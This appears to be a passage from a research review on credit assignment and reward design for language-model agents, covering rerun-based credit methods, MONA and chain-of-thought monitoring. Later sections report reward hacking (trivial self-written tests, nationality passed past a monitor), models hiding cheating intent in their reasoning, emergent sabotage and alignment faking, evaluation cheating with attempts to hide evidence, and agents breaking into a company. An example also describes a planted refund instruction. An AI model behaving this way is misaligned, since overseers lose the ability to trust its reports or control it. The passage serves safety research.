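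*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to train agents that repair real software. For each bug report, a language model writes criteria about which files and functions matter, what kind of edit to expect, whether the agent works methodically, and how many steps it should need. A trained scorer then rates the finished attempt from 0 to 1. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, although the paper describes the method as step-level feedback.

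The reward puts the tests first:

R = (1 − γ)s if the tests fail, and γ + (1 − γ)s if they pass

Here γ is a weight between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.7, a failed attempt earns at most 0.3 and a successful one at least 0.7, so a failure can never score higher than a success. The scorer still ranks the failures, which a strict gate would not do. But a strategy that succeeds less often can still earn a higher average reward. Suppose the rubric gives the thorough bug-fixing strategy a score of 1 and the direct one 0.5. Their average rewards are 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51 and 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.465, so training favours the thorough strategy even though it fixes fewer bugs.

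Han and colleagues tested two models on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench issues.

| Training | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful attempts | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning with tests only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning with tests and rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |

The rubric also reduced the text generated per issue by about 10%. The gains in success, 2.7 and 2.4 points, correspond to 12 to 14 of the 500 issues, and each success rate has a standard error of about 2 points. For the smaller model, reinforcement learning with the rubric added only 1.1 points to what imitation had achieved. Using the scorer to choose the 30-billion-parameter model's actions at run time helped more, raising success from 63.5% to 71.2%.

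### Judges, needless searches and punished exploration

In their search experiments with PPO, Wei and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge each turn. They gave it the correct answer and a fixed scoring scheme. A search turn received 0.1 for correct formatting or −0.2 for incorrect formatting, plus 0.3 if it found helpful information. It lost 0.1 for every search the agent had made so far, including the current one. A correct final answer received 1.

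Without the penalty, three useful searches would earn 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, more than the correct answer, and even a useless search would earn 0.1. When Wei and colleagues removed the penalty, the number of turns became excessive or erratic. When they tripled it to 0.3 per search, accuracy fell.

The scoring scheme may explain the fall in accuracy. With the larger penalty, a useful second search earns 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. An agent could therefore learn to answer too early. The experiment did not measure whether abandoned searches caused the fall.

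Wei and colleagues also tried splitting each attempt into separate training examples, one per turn. Agents trained this way often earned high rewards for their searches but answered poorly. Their average accuracy was 29.3%, compared with 44.7% for agents trained on whole attempts with the same kind of rewards. Wei and colleagues suggest that these agents focused too much on the intermediate rewards. But splitting the attempts also reduced accuracy from 43.2% to 33.5% when agents received only outcome rewards, so the intermediate rewards can explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

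Judges may also prefer long or confident writing. A fixed scheme and access to the answer should limit this, but Wei and colleagues did not test it, since their ablations varied only the search penalty and the number of turns. Zheng and colleagues warn that process rewards invite reward hacking. Process rewards did worse than outcome rewards in one of their two AndroidWorld comparisons, though this could have causes other than reward hacking.

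Across seven datasets, average accuracy was 43.2% with outcome rewards and 44.7% with the judge's rewards. Wei and colleagues report the relative gain, 3.5%. The share of correctly formatted attempts rose much more, from 89.5% to 99.9%. Formatting errors can make a correct answer count as wrong, so the accuracy gain may come from better formatting rather than better searching. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that evaluations still centre on whether whole attempts succeed, which cannot distinguish better formatting from better searching.

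## Whether a credit score measures what a step or an agent contributed: the causal tests of 2026

A credit score can improve training without measuring what a step contributed. If the courier robot received +0.1 for taking the key and −0.1 for skipping it, it would still learn to take the key, but more slowly than with the true advantages of +0.4 and −0.4. A higher success rate therefore doesn't establish that a method has found the turns that mattered. In 2026 several researchers examined whether credit scores measure contribution by working out when an effect can be known at all, rerunning attempts with one step changed, and varying what a judge could see.

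### Credit needs a stated alternative

Taking the key is worth 0.4 more than the policy's average choice and 0.8 more than skipping the key. Both figures are correct, but they compare the action with different alternatives. Zhang's survey defines the contribution of an action a as

Δ = E[ R(a) − R(a') ]

where R(a) and R(a') are the results of taking a and a' from the same state. The researcher has to say how to choose a'. If the policy chooses it, Δ is the advantage, 0.4. If a' is always "skip the key", Δ is 0.8. The answer also depends on what the agent does next. If a robot without the key always picked up a spare one at the door, taking the first key would contribute nothing.

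A language model usually judges a finished run without a stated alternative to compare it with. It may credit the courier for trying the lock because the door opened at that step, even though only luck kept the lock from jamming.

### Two opposite effects behind one record

Zhang describes a procedure that does identify Δ:

1. Restore the exact state before the step, including anything in the environment that the text doesn't show.
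2. Run the original action from that state and, separately, the alternative.
3. Continue both runs with the same policy, time limit and scoring rule.
4. Average the difference in results over many such pairs.

The two runs can share their random events or draw them separately. If the courier's lock behaves identically in both, the difference between the left aisle and the right is 0 every time. With separate draws, the difference can be +1, 0 or −1, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.32.

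Without restored states, the text, the action and the result may not be enough to determine even whether an action helps or harms. In Zhang's example, the agent takes action 1 when a hidden fair coin lands heads and action 0 when it lands tails. The agent always succeeds, and the text before the action is always the same. The table shows two worlds that would produce this record.

| Coin | Action taken | Result | Other action, world A | Other action, world B |
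|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | Success | Would fail | Would succeed |
| Tails | 0 | Success | Would succeed | Would fail |

In world A, action 1 always works and action 0 works only on tails, so action 1 is better by 0.5 on average. In world B, action 0 always works and action 1 works only on heads, so action 1 is worse by 0.5 on average. More records of the same kind cannot show which world the agent is in, because it never takes the other action for a given coin result.

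The example works only because the agent's choice follows the coin, even though the coin's result is not in the text. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, prove that logs are enough when this cannot happen. If the log contains everything the model read and the environment can be replayed, only the model's random sampling can vary its choice. Each choice is then a small randomized experiment, and one can compare the results that followed different actions from the same text. The proof no longer applies if the agent's software has summarized or dropped part of the history. The comparison is also impossible if the agent always makes the same choice.

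Few methods in this field meet either standard. Zhang classifies the scores of critics, process reward models and judges as predictions unless someone has checked them against actual reruns.

### What 42 papers documented

Zhang also audited how 42 papers on credit assignment for language models reported their experiments.

| What the paper reported | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched comparison with credit for whole attempts | 40 |
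| A test of the credit method's own effect | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget in the comparison | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| The extra cost of the credit method, as a direct figure | 21 |
| Variation between repeated training runs | 10 |

Another 21 papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Repeated training was especially rare in work on reasoning, where one paper in 15 reported it. In most of these papers, a reader cannot tell whether a lead of two or three points is larger than the normal variation between training runs. The 42 papers were not a random sample, so the proportions may differ in the wider literature.

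Two people also coded which difficulties each method was designed to address, and agreed on 88.5% of their judgments. Only 10 of the 42 methods addressed missing information about the state, the difficulty that makes the comparison fail in the coin example.

### Rerunning a failed attempt

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses rerunning to find which step caused an agent to fail. In one example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call is the visible error, but it only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier.

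To test a step, the program keeps all earlier steps as they were, has the model choose that step again and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and measures how far the failure rate falls. This complicates the test because the agent also makes every later choice again. Suppose the courier greets a passer-by, skips the key and fails to open the door.

| Step chosen again | Failure rate in the reruns | Apparent effect |
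|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Key | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Aisle | 1 | 0 |
| Lock | 1 | 0 |

The greeting appears to matter as much as the key, because rerunning from the greeting gives the robot another chance to take the key. Shah's rule selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is the key, the last point at which choosing again could still save the run.

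That point need not be a mistake. If the robot takes the key and the lock jams, trying the lock again succeeds 80% of the time, so the rule selects the lock attempt (provided the reruns also redraw the lock's behaviour). Which step the rule selects also depends on the number of reruns. If choosing a late step again would turn 5% of runs into successes, all 20 reruns would fail with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and the rule might select an earlier step instead.

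Testing one step at a time works poorly when two steps cause a failure jointly. In one of Shah's test models, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, so the effect of either step depends on what happens to the other. If a step goes wrong with probability q when the model chooses it again, the two steps together account for 1 − q² of the failure. Shah gives this total as 0.91, so q = 0.3.

| The other step | Effect of each step | Sum for both |
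|---|---|---|
| Stays wrong | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 | 1.40 |
| The model chooses it again | 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Average of the two cases | 0.455 | 0.91 |

As q approaches 0, the first sum approaches 2 and the second approaches 0, so the scores account for either twice the failure or none of it. The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which is also used to divide rewards among teams, and it adds up to the correct total. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third step that had no influence.

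These tests used artificial models in which Shah had planted the causes. They show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but not whether they work on real agents, whose tools may have side effects that a rerun cannot undo. Shah notes that the best language-model judges found the responsible step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs, but does not report how Causal Agent Replay scores on that benchmark.

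### What judges of coding agents measure

He and colleagues tried to measure the effects of steps in real coding agents. Their agents read a bug report and named the files that needed changing, in 499 tasks from 12 software repositories. They measured the outcome as the share of the correct files that the agent named. They chose this task because they could replay it. The environment always returned the same response when they repeated each of 100 actions three times, and no agent's history had been shortened.

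They restarted the agent eight times from each of 190 points, spread across 38 of the tasks, and estimated the effect of the steps leading to each point. Ten of the 190 effects (5.3%) were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Some steps may still have mattered despite the null result, because eight continuations are very few. If the courier made eight runs from the start and eight after taking the key, the estimated effect of the key would have a standard error of about 0.22, and its true effect of 0.4 would fail the significance test more often than not. Many of the coding tasks also left little to detect, since all the continuations had the same result at about half the points. He and colleagues found that how much the results varied depended mainly on the task, and hardly at all on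 a step's position or the tool it used. They conclude that more reruns alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

Their test of judges does not require knowing which step was responsible. For each of 70 runs, they asked a language model twice, with the same instructions, which step was to blame. Only one version let the judge see what happened after the step it was scoring. Seeing the later steps moved the blame later in 59 runs and left it unchanged in 10. The average shift was 54% of the run's length, or about 11 steps in a run of 20. Two other judge models showed similar shifts on 23 runs.

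The judge with the full record chose a step that opened or revealed a correct file in 90% of runs, although such steps made up only 41% of all steps. It was evidently finding relevant steps, though it favored late ones. He and colleagues call the shift a bias because later events are partly consequences of the step being judged. But later events can also provide real information, for example by showing that the agent recovered from an early mistake. The experiment shows that the verdict depends heavily on hindsight, but not that a verdict made without hindsight is more accurate.

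The judge and the reruns gave different answers about which step was most important in 97.1% of cases. He et al. withdrew this result as evidence because the estimates are so noisy that the answers would differ almost every time even if the judge were right.

A score can also predict an agent's behaviour well without explaining the agent's result. When an agent turned to something it had not visited before, a simple predictor that used only the latest tool output had the right target among its top three guesses 32.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a predictor based on dependencies between the program's files. Neither figure measures whether visiting the target helped.

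### Exact replay in a team of agents

When several agents work on one task, a designer also wants to know how much each agent's message contributed. In StarCraft, COMA used a critic to estimate each agent's contribution, because the game could not be reset to an earlier moment. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that many teams of language models can be reset. If each agent reads only the task, fixed instructions and earlier messages, a complete record of that text is the team's full state.

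Their method, C3, goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message and has the agent write several alternatives. The rest of the team then finishes the task several times from each one. The credit for message j is its average result minus the average result of the other messages:

Âⱼ = Q̂ⱼ − mean of the other Q̂

Suppose a planner writes four plans, and a solver succeeds with them 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of the time. The first plan gets a credit of 1 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = +0.67, the middle two get 0 and the last gets −0.67.

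Chen and colleagues call this credit exact, in the sense that its only error is random variation between reruns. This holds only if the program can either read tool outputs, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next from the record, or draw them again with the right probabilities. If a message changes a live website that the program cannot restore, the credit may no longer be exact.

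On a team of two agents, C3 ranked alternative messages using four continuations per message. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.69 with one based on a separate set of 16 continuations, close to the 0.73 between two sets of 16. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29, though it needs no continuations once trained.

Unbiased credit can still be too noisy to use. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for the team's first message in half and checked whether the alternatives ranked in the same order in both halves.

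| Team | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 |
| Workflow with 4 turns | 0.46 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 |

The true values of the alternatives differed very little in the ten-agent chain, with a variance of 0.003 compared with 0.077 in the two-agent chain, while the noise roughly doubled. Matching the two-agent chain's reliability would take roughly 50 times as many continuations per message. The extra continuations may also be pointless, since an opening message that hardly affects the result deserves almost no credit.

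Chen and colleagues then trained the two-agent team on maths problems, with five training runs per method. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, C3 scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, which gives both agents the same credit, and 69.3% for MAPPO, which uses a critic. On the easier GSM8K, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%. Answers in these tests were limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a single training run per method, C3 led MAPPO by about 1.1 points on average across four benchmarks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

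C3 also generated 37% fewer tokens than MAPPO in that second test. In C3, the first agent wrote two messages and the second wrote four replies to each, 10 messages in total, whereas eight separate runs need 16. The reduction depends on this arrangement, and a longer chain with many continuations from each point would use more tokens.

### Removing an agent from the record

SHARP, the method from *Who Deserves the Reward?*, trains teams in which a planner assigns sub-tasks to workers. It credits each worker with the difference between the team's result and the result when that worker's contribution is hidden. The planner receives a share of its workers' average positive credit. Each agent's reward also includes the team's result and a small bonus for valid tool calls.

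In one example, the question is what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. With a search worker, the team gives the correct answer, 92%. Without the worker's findings, the planner relies on memory and answers 85%, so the worker's credit is 1 − 0 = 1.

In another example, the question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reports that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team answers accordingly. Without the worker, the planner answers "Democratic-Republican", which matches the answer key, so SHARP classes the worker as harmful. The comparison correctly measures the worker's effect on the reward, but the reward favors a historically incorrect answer.

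Removing a message also differs from replacing it with another. Chen and colleagues prove that when later agents read the message, leaving a blank gives them an input they would not normally see, and that more reruns cannot remove the resulting bias. Suppose two possible messages lead to success 80% and 40% of the time, while a blank confuses the next agent and leads to success 20% of the time. Subtracting the blank's success rate gives the messages credits of +0.6 and +0.2. The difference between the credits is correct, but both include the damage done by the blank. That offset varies across the run, so it can distort comparisons between agents.

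With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, 1.75 points above MATPO, the best earlier method in the comparison. The headline improvements of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other teams are relative gains over the averages of several baselines, some untrained. The relative gain over MATPO alone is 5.7%.

On MuSiQue, one of the four benchmarks, accuracy was 47.0% without this kind of credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only and 50.8% with both. The test set has 200 questions, so crediting both gained about eight questions and crediting only the planner gained about one. Calculating the credit roughly doubled training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

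SHARP rated 13.0% of worker calls as useful after training, up from 11.0%, and 4.4% as harmful, down from 5.5%. These ratings use the same comparison that SHARP trained on, so they are not an independent check.

Dr. MAS, another 2026 method for teams of agents, improves training without measuring each agent's contribution. According to Zhang, the problem it addresses arises when GRPO uses one average and one standard deviation for agents whose rewards differ, such as when one agent earns 0.9 and 0.7 on two attempts and another earns 0.3 and 0.1.

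| Agent and reward | Credit with shared scaling | Credit with separate scaling |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, 0.9 | +1.26 | +1 |
| First agent, 0.7 | +0.63 | −1 |
| Second agent, 0.3 | −0.63 | +1 |
| Second agent, 0.1 | −1.26 | −1 |

With shared scaling, the first agent's worse attempt gets positive credit and the second agent's better attempt gets negative credit. Dr. MAS scales each agent's rewards separately. According to Zhang, it raised average accuracy on maths tasks by 5.6% and trained stably where ordinary GRPO for teams diverged.

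### Whether training needs true credit

Results like these support a common reply to the causal objections, that an optimizer needs only a useful signal. The courier's policy gradient makes the reply precise. If p is the probability of taking the key, the average update is proportional to

p(1 − p) × [credit for taking − credit for skipping]

Only the difference between the two credits matters. Any positive difference moves the policy in the right direction, and an amount added to both credits acts only as a baseline. The offset from a blank message is therefore harmless when the algorithm compares messages written at the same point. Credit for the lucky lock is also harmless, because the robot has no other action there. Random errors cancel over many runs.

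Errors that always favour the same action do not cancel out, and how large an error is tolerable depends on how much the decision matters. For the key, the true difference is 0.8, so a scorer could overrate skipping it by 0.7 and the robot would still learn to take it. In a run of 60 turns, many choices may change the chance of success by only 0.02. A scorer that consistently overrates the worse option by 0.03 would then train the agent to choose it. The preference that He and colleagues found for late steps that touch the right file is an error of this kind if those steps do not contribute.

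The training results of Chen and colleagues are mixed on whether more accurate credit trains better teams. C3 had the most accurate credit and trained the best team, which suggests that accuracy helps. But MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit, beat MAPPO by five points on MATH500, so a crude signal can be more useful than a critic's finer one. The methods also differed in how their runs were arranged, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

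The reply does not apply to explaining a single failure. A developer who asks which step made one run fail has no other runs over which the errors can cancel, and a score that ranks actions correctly only on average may pick the wrong step. Reruns can answer the question in principle, but in the coding study they did not establish an effect for any of the 190 points tested.

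## How the choice of reward affects oversight and safety, 2022 to 2026

The choice between rewarding an agent's steps and rewarding its results determines how much of its behaviour people have to understand. They can reward a result by measuring it, however the agent reached it, but to reward steps someone has to judge the steps themselves. Since 2022 researchers have debated which is safer once agents can do things that their supervisors cannot follow.

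### The case for supervising processes

In a 2022 post for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for judging a system's individual steps. In a *process-based* system, the designer splits a task into parts that people understand, and people supervise the reasoning in each part. In an *outcome-based* system, training adjusts all the parts together to improve a final score. For example, a developer could train an outcome-based business adviser on the profits that followed its decisions, or a process-based one on whether each decision looked good to a supervisor beforehand.

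Their practical argument is that for some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over several decades, the result arrives too late to train on, but people can still judge the reasoning. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan for deploying it, although they had never watched a similar telescope unfold.

Any outcome measure is a proxy, and a sufficiently capable system will raise it by whatever means is easiest, which may include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. People have a better chance of preventing this if they understand what each part of the system does and why.

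Stuhlmüller and Byun doubted that developers would keep to a process-based design. Training a whole system end to end almost always improves any single metric, but it gradually changes what the parts do until nobody can interpret them separately. End-to-end training had already displaced more structured systems in vision and language processing. They hoped that an advanced process-based system would reject changes that made its parts harder to understand. One reader asked why anyone would build in that rule, given the pressure to improve results. DeepSeek-R1 later fit the pattern they feared, since it learned to reason from outcome rewards.

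Another comment on the Ought post suggested using limited human supervision to specify the outcome better. This is sensible for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it does not help with a forecast for 2050.

A more basic objection is that an agent can also game judged steps. Policies have padded their solutions to collect step scores, a problem PURE tried to prevent, and a judge can approve a step that only looks useful. Judging steps may also limit an agent to what its judge understands. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go player Lee Sedol turned out to be brilliant, but a human judge would probably have scored it badly because it looked like a blunder to top players.

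### MONA

Even good step scores don't prevent an agent from gaming its reward if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that the agent then learns steps that look good and also set up a high reward later. They call this *multi-step reward hacking* when it requires at least two steps. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, stops training from passing later rewards back to earlier steps.

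Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected return, which includes all later rewards. MONA favours the action that maximizes

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and the approval r_A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing the action's results, and no later reward affects the credit for the action.

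Suppose the robot receives the reward of 1 when a sensor reports that the courier's door is open. While taking the key, the robot can also adjust the sensor so that it always reports an open door. The overseer does not know that the adjustment has this effect. It forecasts 0.80 for taking the key and 0.75 for taking the key and adjusting the sensor, because the adjustment looks like a waste of time.

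| First action | Overseer's forecast | Average later reward | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Take the key and adjust the sensor | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Ordinary training includes the overseer's forecast but still teaches the robot to adjust the sensor. MONA does not, as long as the overseer slightly prefers the plain action, even if the overseer never discovers the trick. But if the adjustment looked like useful maintenance and the overseer forecast 0.85, MONA would teach it too.

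In effect, the overseer replaces the critic in a one-step actor-critic method. A critic learns from recorded rewards, so it would learn to assign the adjusted sensor a value of 1, whereas the overseer's forecast does not change with those rewards. Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the recorded reward, which here puts the adjusted sensor first, but approval is meant to change that ranking.

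MONA can still produce good long-term plans if the forecasts are good. Farquhar and colleagues proved that it finds the best policy when r_A equals the value of the next state under the best policy. When r_A is the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert in every state. Both results measure success by the reward alone and assume exact forecasts and perfect optimization.

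### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they had designed to contain a hack that raises reward. Both methods received the same supervision.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned rewards for writing valid, correct tests and for the share of its own tests that its code passed. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on tests it had not written. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards and wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method.

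In the second, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers set the correct answers to match nationality every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

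The ordinarily trained model's reward exceeded the limit of 0.4, while the MONA model's roughly reached it. Both kinds of model almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The ordinarily trained model had therefore learned to pass on the nationality without mentioning it. MONA's lower reward was the better result in this task because the other model's extra reward came from discrimination.

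The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The attempt ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the agent can get more reward by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. This hack takes many more steps than those in the language tasks, which take two.

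In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tabulated the final figures from the data Farquhar and colleagues released, and added short training runs in which a learned model supplied the approval.

| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact forecasts (released data) | 99.9% | 0.0% |
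| MONA with learned forecasts (Heath's best run) | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows confirm the published contrast but do not independently repeat the full training. The third row is weak evidence of safety, because the agent usually failed at the task. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has not learned to push one box into the hole has had little chance to discover the benefit of pushing in two.

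Training with MONA also removed a hack that an agent had already learned. Farquhar and colleagues started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training replaced it with the intended behaviour. This shows that MONA changes which behaviour earns reward, as well as which strategies the agent tries.

Ordinary training does not always lead to reward hacking. In an environment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the models to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried this but settled on ordinary bidding, as they did under MONA.

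### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a plan from the plan's eventual success if the overseer sees no merit in the early steps. Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. They intend MONA for systems whose mistakes people can no longer reliably detect. They do not recommend it for current systems, for which they consider monitoring and repairing reward functions sufficient.

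When the researchers added noise to the forecasts in Camera Dropbox, the agent had to consider more future steps to perform well, but looking further ahead also made hacking more likely. The agent also had to look further ahead to complete the task when it had no forecasts.

Checking forecasts against results to make them more accurate can bring back reward hacking. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as approval. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality.

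For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out several ways of generating step labels automatically, including Math-Shepherd's continuations. The same objection applies to most methods that trace credit back from a final result, even accurate ones. In the courier example, exact reruns would show that adjusting the sensor raises the recorded reward by 0.2. Training would then reinforce the adjustment because it did raise the reward, even though it is the wrong action. More accurate credit assignment makes an agent better at earning the reward it is given, so it helps only if that reward is right.

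Filan (2025) questioned the programming result in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Filan argued that trivial tests are still correct, so a reward for correctness should score them as highly as thorough ones, and MONA would then not favour thorough tests. Lindner replied that the language model rating the tests probably also favoured more comprehensive ones. He thought this was realistic, because a human judge would also find ten identical tests odd, but said the developers had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. MONA's success here may therefore have depended on a preference that the raters' instructions did not mention.

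MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, a model can write code that lists the expected answer to each of its own tests. Lindner said that a penalty for long code prevented this, but Farquhar and colleagues note that the penalty probably also encouraged the hack of writing trivial tests in ordinary training, since such tests allow very short code. This may exaggerate the difference between MONA and ordinary training.

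Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge. A coding agent may be able to hide a complete hack within a single turn. Filan also raised Richard Ngo's argument that an overseer who has to imagine where a step will lead can misjudge even a small one. For example, an overseer who imagines a bestseller might reward an AI system for writing the first paragraph of a work of propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to manipulate the forecast for its current action, although it no longer has an incentive to prepare for manipulating later forecasts.

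### Rewards on reasoning text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It also reports researchers' concern that changes in training could make the reasoning less revealing.

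In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested one such change by penalizing a model when its reasoning text revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to stop revealing the intention but often went on cheating, because this avoided the penalty without giving up the reward for cheating.

A model may also hide its reasons even when it isn't penalized for stating them. In one of their loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of the summaries while using it in its decisions. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the experiment, and that this affected which strategies it tried. If so, a developer cannot keep reasoning text honest just by never penalizing it.

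OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its automated graders had accidentally seen the reasoning text of models in training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI offered two pieces of evidence that its mistake had done little harm. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. A score for how much the models' reasoning revealed also stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

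Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure had raised about using the affected models. The evidence still might not reveal a rare effect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those attempts. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would happen in 15 of every million attempts. (The review gives 150, apparently an arithmetic slip.) If the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens, as the review supposes, those attempts would contain about 150 million tokens. The model could learn to stop mentioning such wishes while its score for revealing its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood Research put the chance that training had suppressed evidence of this kind at about 3%.

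OpenAI has since added results from its full set of monitoring tests to the published safety documents for GPT-5.4 Thinking and three earlier models. It has also released data and code so that other developers can run many of the tests. Regular testing should detect a large decline in how much a model's reasoning reveals, but it is less likely to show that a model has stopped mentioning something it rarely mentioned before.

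### When cheating spreads beyond the task

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards on some tasks can lead a model to misbehave on others. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic training environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations where it had never been rewarded for doing so. For example, it cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and attempted to sabotage safety research.

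Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three other measures were effective:

- preventing the model from cheating during training
- using a wider variety of situations in safety training
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a method called *inoculation prompting*

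With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread to other misbehaviour. The same rewards favoured the same actions, so the difference came from how the instructions changed the meaning of those actions. Credit assignment methods do not capture this effect, because they specify which actions to strengthen but not what else the model will learn from them.

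The researchers supplied knowledge of the hacks and chose environments that allowed them. Their study therefore shows that the spread can happen in realistic training, but not how often it happens when developers are trying to prevent cheating.

### Cheating in the evaluations of 2026

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to make it hard to measure how capable a model was. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate depended mainly on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

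| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The last row resembles what happens in training when an outcome check misses cheating and rewards it as a success. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's safety document for the model also acknowledges cases of cheating.

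METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. If OpenAI and METR could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, they would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring, its willingness to share incidents, and its practice of not training against the reasoning text. By the same argument, a later model that appeared to misbehave much less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR considered this plausible partly because the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence.

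METR conducted the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

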